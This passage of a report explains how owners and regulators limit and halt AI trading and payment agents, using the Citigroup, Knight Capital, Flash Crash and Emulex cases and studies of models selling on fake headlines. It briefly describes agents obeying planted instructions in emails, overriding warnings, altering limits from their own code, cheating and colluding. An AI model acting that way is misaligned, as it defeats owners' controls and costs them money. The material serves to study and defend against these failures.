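| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
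| Spending cap | The wallet adds up what the agent's key has spent and refuses anything above the cap | The agent approves another contract to withdraw tokens later, and the wallet does not count the approval as spending |
| Allowlist | The wallet deals only with addresses the owner has listed | A listed exchange will still swap good tokens for worthless ones |
| Time delay | Large transfers wait, for example 24 hours, and the owner can cancel | Nobody is watching, or the payment was urgent |
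| Second signature | Large transfers need another key, held by a person or a separate system | The second signer approves everything |

A time delay is the closest thing a blockchain has to a reversible payment, but it is a poor fit for some tasks. An agent that must repay part of a loan before the lending contract sells the collateral can't wait a day. The owner could exempt repayments to that contract and delay everything else.

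Algithami also describes signing schemes that divide control of a key among several parties, so that a thief who breaks into one machine gets nothing usable. These schemes do not limit what the parties can sign together. If the second signer is another agent that runs on the same model and reads the same forged invoice, it may well make the same mistake as the first.

### Fifty agents within their limits

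A company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers might cap it at $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. The per-payment cap would stop the agent from paying $3,000 on a $300 bill, but not from paying $450 on a $45 bill. If the agent failed completely and paid a fraudster as often as it could, the daily cap would stop it after four payments of $500, so the company could lose at most $2,000 in a day.

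The company is pleased with the agent and sets up 49 more, each with the same caps. The most it can lose in a day is now

50 × $2,000 = $100,000

If the agents share a fault that appears on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday evening, the loss could reach $300,000 without any agent breaking a limit. Fifty agents are unlikely to fail independently on the same day, but they can easily fail together if they run on the same model and read the same supplier list.

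The remedy is to cap the owner's total, here at $5,000 a day across all 50 agents. All the agents must draw on a single counter, which the software must check and update in one step. If these were separate steps, all 50 agents could check the counter while it stood at $4,600 and then each send $400, for a combined $20,000. If the counter resets at midnight, the agents can spend $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this.

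One faulty agent can use up a shared cap and block other agents' legitimate payments. Keeping the individual caps as well reduces this problem. If each agent is limited to $2,000, it takes three faulty agents to exhaust the $5,000 shared cap.

A limit on an owner's combined total requires knowing which agents belong to that owner, and often nobody does. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set an aggregate threshold for each customer, but a broker sees only the accounts on its own books. On a blockchain, anyone can create a new wallet for free. An owner who wants to limit the total across all its agents must therefore fund them from one account and set the limit there.

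### Setting a cap from the largest tolerable loss

The $5,000 in this example comes from working backwards. Let L be the largest loss the owner can accept, D the number of days before someone notices a problem and stops the agents, and r the share of the money the owner expects to recover. The daily cap for all agents together is

C = L ÷ (D × (1 − r))

The company can accept a loss of $15,000, may not notice a problem until the end of a three-day weekend, and assumes it will recover nothing. Its daily cap is $15,000 ÷ 3 = $5,000. If someone checked the payments every day, D, the number of days before detection, would fall to 1 and the company could allow $15,000 a day. For settled blockchain transactions, r, the share of losses recovered, should normally be zero.

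The formula may give a cap that is too low for the business, such as $5,000 a day for a company with $12,000 in daily bills. Raising the cap would increase the possible loss, so it is usually better to keep it and have a person approve the largest bills, which then do not count towards the agents' total.

For trading, the loss depends on how far the price can move before the agent or its owner gets out. If the worst fall to plan for is a fraction s of the price, the largest position is

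N = L ÷ s

An investor with $20,000 who can accept a $3,000 loss, and who plans for a 30% fall overnight, should cap the position at $10,000, or half the account. At five times leverage, the median in the fleet of crypto futures agents that Barton and colleagues followed, the same account would hold a $100,000 position. A 30% fall would then cost $30,000, which is more than the account contains.

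Market value is the wrong measure for some positions, such as the crash insurance in the earlier example. A limit on options should instead apply to what they would lose in a specified crash.

### The Citigroup error of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that one tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the dollar-value field. This created an order for 58 million units of an index worth more than $7,600 each. The resulting basket contained 349 stocks and totalled $444 billion.

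The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on a price feed that was down. The software had filled in a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England arm that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but without the price feed its message showed only that the value could not be found. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

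| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected on arrival there | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted for sale over the day | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

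The trading algorithm sold only $1.4 billion because it was spreading the sales over the whole day. At 09:07 the trader noticed a large and growing position that should not have been there, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. European share indices had fallen sharply for a few minutes, with one down just over 4% from the previous day's close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA later fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

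The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket by value, but they applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, and the control suspended only eight orders. Human monitoring did not make up for these gaps. A team covering for colleagues on leave failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and a second team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

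Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the limit per stock to $250 million, returned the price control to 5% and added a $4 billion block on whole baskets in London. The basket block would have prevented this error, but it is still about 69 times the size of the intended trade. A mistake that turned $58 million into $580 million would pass both that block and the limit per stock, since the average order would be only about $1.7 million.

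An AI agent would probably handle 711 warnings no better than the trader did. The model would receive them as more text to interpret, and it could also choose "override" to complete its task. Asking the agent's owner to approve each trade helps only while the owner reads the requests, and people who approve dozens of routine trades tend to stop reading. RTS 6 has a stricter procedure for orders that a firm wants to send despite a block. An exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The risk department must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so whoever placed the order cannot override the block alone.

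The price of −1 was a separate problem. Two of the safeguards needed a market price, and when it was missing, one showed a false number and the other a vague message. Step 3 of the check above therefore rejects an order when there is no recent price.

European supervisors have since paid more attention to these controls. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade checks followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and led to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. The briefing is not binding.

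### Fifteen published designs without hard limits

Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in academic designs for trading agents. They selected 15 designs from 127 candidate papers and rated each on its published description. Six earned partial credit for containing losses, and none earned full credit.

Seven of the 15 had released their code. In none of these releases did code outside the model enforce a position cap, a limit on total losses or a stop-loss, which closes a position once its loss reaches a set level. In TradingAgents, the most popular design, the model fills in a stop-loss field when it writes its report, but nothing acts on it. FinAgent's code contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never runs that strategy. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

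By default, ContestTrade runs code written by the model inside its main program, without isolating it. That code might be able to change a spending limit added to the same program, so a deployer could not rely on the limit. A limit "outside the model" therefore has to be in a separate system with its own permissions.

The seven releases are research prototypes that produce recommendations or run tests on past prices. None can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits have not cost anyone money in the code as released. An AI model did much of the code review, although its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings and a separate automated search confirmed that the releases could not place live orders. The audit is weak evidence about the systems that banks or brokers run. DX Terminal Pro, for example, did have limits outside the model.

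The results matter mostly to people who build on these designs. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who connects it to a brokerage account will have only the broker's limits unless they add their own.

### Losses that limits allow or cause

An agent can do a lot of damage without breaking a limit. The investor with a $10,000 position cap can tolerate a loss of $3,000. If each trade costs 2.3%, as in DX Terminal Pro, an agent that trades $10,000 at a time pays $230 in fees per trade, or $3,220 after 14 trades, even if the price never moves. A position cap limits only what the account can lose at once, so the account needs a second cap on total trading or on the day's accumulated loss. Size limits also don't prevent forbidden behaviour in small amounts, such as an agent trading with itself or two agents quietly colluding.

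Loss limits that close positions automatically can deepen a fall in price. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $97 on bad news, and three groups of agents have stop-losses at $97, $96 and $95. Each group's sales push the price down by another $1.50. The first group sells and the price drops to $95.50, which triggers the second group. Their sales take it to $94, which triggers the third, and the price ends at $92.50. The stop-losses have turned a 3% fall into a 7.5% fall. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, stop-losses set at 3% turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than 50%.

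They recommend that a breached loss limit stop the agent from trading but leave its position open. This avoids the chain of sales, but the owner still holds the shares and can lose more if the price keeps falling. A stop-loss does not guarantee a maximum loss either, since a share that closes at $98 and opens the next morning at $85 will sell at around $85. In both cases the size of the position limits the loss, which is a reason to work out N before choosing any stop-loss.

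If an agent has borrowed to trade, the exchange or lending contract can still force a sale after the agent is stopped. Only a cap on leverage, applied before the agent buys, reduces that risk.

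## Automatic shutdown of agents and markets

Shutdowns supplement caps on what an agent can spend or hold by limiting how long it can keep losing money. A kill switch stops one agent or firm from acting and cancels its open orders. A circuit breaker is a trading venue's rule for pausing trading for everyone after a large price move. Both must work faster than losses grow, but they can also cause losses by interrupting an operation partway through.

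### The parts of a shutdown

A shutdown starts when software outside the model detects that a measurement, called a trigger, has crossed a set threshold. The table gives five common triggers, with invented settings for a small trading account.

| Trigger | Example setting | What it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Account down $3,000 since the morning | Bad trades of any kind | The money has already gone, and a strategy like the crash insurance above may show no loss for years |
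| Order rate | More than 20 orders in a minute | Loops and repeated orders | Misses a single enormous order |
| Stale data | Latest price more than 10 seconds old | Broken price feeds | A faulty feed may put new times on old prices |
| Missed heartbeat | No "still running" signal for 30 seconds | Crashed programs and lost connections | A badly behaved agent can keep sending the signal |
| Unusual pattern | Buys back what it has just sold, five times in a row | Some faults that the other triggers miss | Needs a record of normal behaviour, and often misfires |

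A person or software then has to decide whether to act on the trigger. Software can decide in a fraction of a second, while a private investor who is asleep may not respond for eight hours. A sensible compromise is to let software stop the agent but require a person to restart it, as RTS 6 does for strategies that have been repeated too many times.

The next step is to disable the credentials the agent uses to send instructions. This should happen before anyone cancels its orders, because an agent that still has access may detect that an order is gone and place it again. The cancelling software needs its own credentials, or the firm will lose the ability to cancel orders when it disables the agent's. On a blockchain, revoking a key is itself a transaction, and the agent's last payments may settle first. Any approval the agent has given another contract to withdraw tokens also stays in force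 until the owner cancels it separately.

RTS 6 requires investment firms to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders at every venue, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. Some orders will trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm must get the final list of trades from the broker or venue.

An agent's open positions keep gaining or losing value after the agent stops. The owner can keep them, sell them or offset them with an opposite trade, but selling a large position quickly will push the price down.

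Before restarting the agent, the owner should check its records against the broker's and find out what went wrong. Starting it with an empty memory is also safer. Vaid's agents often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, so a restart that keeps the old conversation may also keep the fault.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a fault depends on how quickly it loses money and how long it runs:

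Loss = ℓ × (t₁ + t₂) + U

Here ℓ is the loss per minute, t₁ is the time until someone or something detects the fault, t₂ is the time then needed to halt the agent, and U is the cost of closing the remaining positions. Suppose an agent loses $200 a minute by trading back and forth. Its owner notices after ten minutes, takes two more to stop it, and pays $600 to close the remaining position. The loss is $200 × 12 + $600 = $3,000.

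The formula can also be used to find the longest acceptable delay. If the owner can accept a loss of only $1,500, detection and halting together must take no more than ($1,500 − $600) ÷ $200 = 4.5 minutes. An owner who needs ten minutes to notice a problem therefore needs an automatic trigger, however quickly the switch works once pressed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The account below comes from the SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

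Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In late July the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server ran the old function when customers' orders arrived. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and the server now kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

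The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

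Staff also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

If Knight's $460 million loss had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the firm would have lost about $10.2 million a minute. The table shows how much it would have lost at that rate if trading had been halted sooner.

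| Time from first bad order to halt | Unwanted positions | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12m | $0.9m | $459m |
| 30 seconds | $74m | $5m | $455m |
| 4 minutes | $591m | $41m | $419m |
| 45 minutes | $6.65bn | $460m | – |

Knight almost certainly did not lose money at an even rate. The failed fix added seven faulty servers partway through, so the first 30 seconds probably did less damage than the average. The $460 million also already includes U, the cost of getting out of the positions, which tends to grow faster than the positions do. If the whole loss came from Knight moving prices against itself in proportion to the size of its position, a position 1/90 as large would cost 1/90 as much per share to unwind. The total would then be 1/8,100 of $460 million, or about $57,000. A halt after 30 seconds would probably have limited the loss to somewhere between that and $5 million.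 Even at $5 million, it would have avoided about 99% of the loss.

The choice of trigger would have mattered. A heartbeat check would have missed the fault because the servers were running normally. A trigger on the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate. The SEC suggested checking the orders leaving the router against those entering it. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build one.

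Knight had also taken a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when one of its desks generated price quotes from data left over from a weekend test. The firm changed that system but did not consider whether others needed similar controls.

### Why a halt can't wait for the model

The first problem with relying on an AI agent to watch the market and stop itself is speed. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, the most popular of the 15 academic designs they examined. It took a median of more than 240 seconds to reach a decision over five runs. They used the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning, so normal use would be slower. They put a suitable reaction time at about ten seconds for daily trading and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for high-frequency trading.

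None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a model. Three designs received partial credit for quick reactions. QuantAgent can raise an alert when prices swing abnormally, but several agents must then process it. TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but the team is made up of AI agents that must debate first. TradingGroup lets the user set loss thresholds but cannot detect a sudden shock.

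A four-minute delay costs an investor about $400 on a $10,000 position in a share that is falling by 1% a minute. At Knight's rate of loss, it would cost $41 million. A faster model would reduce these losses, but the model deciding whether to stop would still be the one that made the mistake. If it has misread a payout as a crash, it will probably misread the alarm too.

Alternatively, ordinary software can freeze the agent's orders as soon as a trigger goes off. The model can still be useful afterwards, for instance by summarising what happened for the person who decides whether to restart.

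People are often too slow as well. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to supervise every action an agent takes. The Bank of England and the FCA convene a consortium of people from banks, technology firms and universities to discuss AI. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members worried that agents could shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. Even when a single decision takes four minutes, a bank needs much longer to find the right manager and get permission to switch something off.

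### The 2010 Flash Crash and the pauses that followed

A firm's kill switch can't help when many firms' systems are working as designed and the market still fails. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Wang and Saxena estimate that nearly $1 trillion in value briefly vanished.

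In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, traced the fall to an already volatile market and one large order. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

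High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The algorithm sold faster in response to this volume, although there were few real buyers. The selling spread to individual shares, where many firms' systems stopped trading because prices had moved too far. With so few orders left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

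The fall in the futures ended after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and prices began to rise. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large order mattered. US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

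The market-wide circuit breakers of the time never triggered, because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. US exchanges soon introduced pauses for single shares, and in 2013 began replacing them with a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. It works as follows:

1. Software calculates a reference price for each share, based on the average price of its trades over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that price. For most large companies the band is 5% either side, so a share with a reference price of $100 can trade only between $95 and $105.
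3. If sellers' lowest asking price drops to $95, or buyers' highest bid rises to $105, the share has 15 seconds to move back inside the band.
4. If it doesn't, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

The band would have prevented the one-cent trades, but it moves with the price. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its reference price falls too, and the share stays within about 4% of it. After half an hour, the share has lost 26% of its value without a pause. The rule guards against sudden jumps, but in some conditions it may not stop even those. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, a false headline crashed the price without triggering a pause.

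The regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers, which are now based on the S&P 500. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

| | Firm's kill switch | Limit Up-Limit Down | US market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | One agent or firm | Trading in one share | Trading in all shares |
| What triggers it | Losses, order rates or data faults | A price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in a day |
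| How long it lasts | Until someone restarts the agent | Usually five minutes | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |

A firm still needs its own switch to shut down a faulty agent, because a market pause does not disconnect the agent. When trading resumes, the agent can continue its faulty behaviour.

### A market-wide switch for faulty AI

In a speech in June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need a further guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

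Such a switch could take at least three forms. The simplest would stop all trading, but circuit breakers already do that when prices fall far enough. An AI switch would add something only if it acted earlier, on evidence that models were malfunctioning. Regulators would have to collect that evidence from many firms at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June note that some errors spread slowly and may become visible only when someone compares firms.

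A second form of shutdown would stop only orders from AI agents. Venues would need to identify those orders, but a broker's order for Ford shares looks the same whether a person or an agent chose it. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants firms to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Without such records, a switch would miss some agents' orders and block some placed by people. The switch could also make a crash worse by removing buyers. In 2010 some share prices fell to a cent partly because automated traders had withdrawn, and an AI switch would force a similar withdrawal.

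In the third form, the model provider would turn off a faulty model. This would quickly stop every agent that depends on the model, including those working properly. An agent about to repay a loan would stop along with the one that was dumping shares. Turning off a popular model would also amount to a deliberate outage, and according to the consortium's June minutes, a provider's outage could spread trouble between firms within minutes.

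Some consortium members also asked in February whether AI creates dangers for markets beyond those of older trading algorithms. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable and operate at a larger scale. If AI doesn't create new dangers, better use of existing circuit breakers may be enough. The case for a separate switch rests mostly on what agents might do later, since the most important financial functions still make little use of agents.

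### How a halt can cause losses

**False alarms.** Suppose a firm runs 50 trading agents and checks each one every minute of a 390-minute trading day, making 19,500 checks a day. If the trigger misfires once in 10,000 checks, the firm will have about two false halts a day, or nearly 490 in a year of 250 trading days. If each false halt costs $2,000 in missed trades and staff time, the total is about $975,000 a year. The trigger is worth having only if it prevents real losses greater than that. Loosening the threshold might save the firm money, but the trigger might then miss a real fault.

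Requiring two triggers before a full shutdown would prevent most false alarms, though not as many as if the triggers were independent, because a hectic market can set off both at once. The first response could also be less disruptive, such as a one-minute pause while software checks the agent's positions against the broker's records. A market-wide switch has no similarly mild option, because a false alarm would interrupt everyone's trading.

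An investor who needs cash today and sees the market down 6% may sell at once for fear that trading will halt at 7%. If enough investors do this, they cause the halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

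In the United States, by contrast, a working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the trading halts of March 2020 and found no significant rush to sell beforehand. The rush in China was probably worse because its two thresholds were close together. AI agents might cause such rushes again, because any agent can use the rule to calculate how close the market is to a halt, and many could sell at the same point.

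An automatic halt can interrupt a hedge, which is a position meant to offset the risk of another. Suppose an agent plans to buy $1 million of shares and sell $1 million of index futures, so that a general fall in the market would cost its firm little. If a halt comes after the purchase but before the sale, the firm owns $1 million of unprotected shares, and a 5% fall costs it about $50,000. A switch designed to treat the two trades as a pair could finish the second or reverse the first.

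Pauses in single shares can do the same to a whole market. On 24 August 2015, the Limit Up-Limit Down mechanism paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like a share). Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings could not easily price or hedge those holdings, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

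An automatic shutdown can stop an agent partway through a payment. If the agent has changed dollars into euros but not yet paid the supplier, the company is left with the euros and an unpaid bill. It is worse if the payment has been sent but the agent has not yet read the confirmation, because the agent may pay again after a restart. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference number, so that the bank can reject a second instruction with the same number. The shutdown should also block new payments but let the bank complete those it has already accepted.

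According to the February minutes, some members of the consortium feared that using a kill switch on a faulty system might also hold up payments across the financial system. A bank that relies on an agent for essential payments therefore needs another way to make them before it can safely use the switch.

Some smart contracts have a pause function, but many do not, and nobody can stop those while the blockchain is running. Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that obscure where cryptocurrency came from, kept operating after the US government imposed sanctions on it in 2022. An agent's owner can revoke its key but cannot undo what the agent has already started in such a contract.

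A pause function also creates risks, because whoever controls it can freeze other people's money, and an attacker may steal that control. In a lending contract, a complete pause would stop borrowers from repaying while the value of their ether collateral falls, and the contract may sell that collateral as soon as it restarts. A safer pause would block new loans and sales of collateral but still accept repayments.

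### How many firms could stop an agent today

The surveys suggest that many firms are poorly prepared, although none of the figures is a good measure of whether a shutdown would work. Around half of firms in the Bank of England's survey with the FCA reported ongoing monitoring, but this covered AI systems in general, not agents specifically. "Ongoing" may also mean a monthly review, which would have been too slow to help Knight.

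Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software to banks, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. They give no sample size or method. Because the figure combines kill switches with reporting protocols, it might include banks that have a working switch but no protocol. It is therefore weak evidence of how many banks have a kill switch, though it is a reason to ask them.

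Neither survey figure shows how many firms have an incident playbook, the written plan for what staff should do when an agent fails. The June minutes outline a possible four-step version: identify the type of failure, detect the signs of it, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. That order is reasonable for a slow problem, such as an agent that gives customers slightly wrong answers. But when losses grow by the minute, as they did during the 45 minutes Knight's staff spent on diagnosis, the firm has to contain the failure as soon as the signs appear.

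Firms also need to rehearse the playbook. A firm can run its agent in a test account, set off each trigger in turn, and measure t₁ + t₂ as the time until the last cancellation is confirmed. The test should include a failed price feed and absent staff, as at Citigroup in 2022.

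## How bad input data turns into losses

Hard limits and shutdowns may not prevent a loss from bad data, because an agent sometimes loses money by doing nothing.

For example, an investor's agent holds 200 shares and has instructions to sell if the price drops below $48. At 10:00 the price feed freezes at $50. Over the next two hours the real price falls to $40, but the agent keeps reading $50 and does not sell. When the feed recovers, the agent sells at $40 instead of about $48, so the delay costs the investor about $1,600 (200 × $8). A shutdown trigger based on losses would not have helped if it used the same feed, because the frozen price showed no loss.

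### Seven kinds of bad data

| Problem | What the agent sees | How a well-behaved agent loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A normal-looking price that is out of date | It holds a falling share because the price seems fine |
| Wrong data | A precise figure, such as a price with a misplaced decimal point | It sells a sound asset or buys far too much |
| True data misread | Correct figures in a confusing order or format | It mistakes last year's profit for this year's |
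| A price moved in a thin market | Real trades at a real price | It buys, or lends against an asset, at a price that soon collapses |
| False news | A plausible report in a feed it is supposed to use | It sells before the correction arrives |
| A planted instruction | An email or web page with text addressed to the agent | It obeys the text as if its owner had written it |
| A stored error | Its own earlier note | It repeats a mistake after the source has been corrected |

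An AI agent can misread accurate data, and checking each number against its source would not catch the mistake. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a second study by Wang and Saxena, cites an experiment on AI agents that set prices. A rival could shift the agents' prices by changing the number format, the order of competitors or the commentary, without changing any values.

An owner who looks only at returns could easily miss a faulty news feed. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gave trading agents other companies' headlines, relabelled as if they were about the right stock. Total returns were 2.2 percentage points lower than with the correct headlines, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the normal runs, yet they apparently gained little from it even when it was correct.

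Dating errors can also mislead the owner before the agent trades. The same study describes tests on past data that match news to prices by calendar date. In these tests, an agent that makes its decisions at market close sees headlines from later that evening, which can make it look better at predicting prices than it is.

### The Emulex hoax of August 2000

False news caused large losses long before AI agents existed. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each, which means he sold borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. By 24 August the price had passed $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000.

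That evening Jakob emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution company where he had recently worked. The SEC (2000) gives the following timeline for the next morning, in New York time:

- **9:30.** Internet Wire issued the release. It falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would report a loss instead of a profit.
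- **10:13.** A news service ran a headline based on the release.
- **10:13 to 10:29.** Investors traded 2.3 million shares, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of its market value.
- **10:29.** Nasdaq halted trading after Emulex told it that the release was false.

The share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in those 16 minutes, according to the SEC (2001). Trading resumed later that day and the price closed at $105.75. An investor who held 300 shares throughout lost nothing, while one who sold them at $60 received $18,000 for shares worth $31,725 by the close.

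Jakob made about $241,000 from his short position and from buying shares near their lowest price. He pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud. The motive is still common. People behind a false report about Farmland Partners, an American landowner, had also bet that its shares would fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

### How three models responded to fake headlines

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether the same kind of news would mislead AI models. They used three small, fast models: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and could buy, sell or hold.

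The researchers created 108 market situations. Each combined one of the three stocks with one of nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and a position that was either just bought or already down 3%. Half also included a single unsourced headline reporting that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. The researchers gave each model every situation three times.

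DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold the entire position. Luna never traded without the headline, so price changes alone do not explain its sales. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold when the researchers replaced the headline with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, attributing each to the source under which it originally appeared.

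| Item shown to the model | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

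Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the two explosions, and in 307 of those it replied that the report needed confirmation. It was less cautious about Emulex. A model that responds cautiously to one false report may therefore still sell everything in response to another.

Gemini's results suggest that some apparent caution comes from remembering a known hoax, which would not protect against a new one. The researchers had changed "Barack Obama" in the 2013 tweet to "the President". With the original name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

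The test was harsh because the models could not look for a second source, and selling is a reasonable response to a real accounting investigation. But the models could have held the position or sold only part of it, and they mostly sold all of it based on one unsourced sentence. When many agents read the same headline, their sales can also move the market.

### What false news costs

A false report often loses the owner less money than its effect on decisions would suggest. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena ran about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, mostly with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated information changed the decision 62% of the time. When they repeated the same decision 150 times without it, the decision never changed, so chance does not explain the effect. The model responded more to how authoritative a claim looked than to any evidence for it.

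Larger models were only partly better. In a smaller test of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune when the researchers marked the false item as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the item appeared as an ordinary headline. A deployer that tests an agent with labelled fakes may therefore get much better results than it would in real use.

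The researchers also replayed two months of trading with a $10,000 account that could borrow another $10,000. Repeated false bad news left the account $309 worse off on average than under normal trading. Repeated false good news made the account's largest fall from its peak 7.9 points deeper. It still left the account $1,309 better off because most of the stocks happened to rise, so profit is a poor sign that an agent's data is sound.

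*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured the cost over a longer period. The simulated system traded ten large American stocks with $1 million, combining a price forecast with a language model's rating of the news, and returned 19.2% over 14 months. The researchers then altered one company's headlines on a single day, in ways human readers would not notice, and repeated the simulation for every available combination of company and day.

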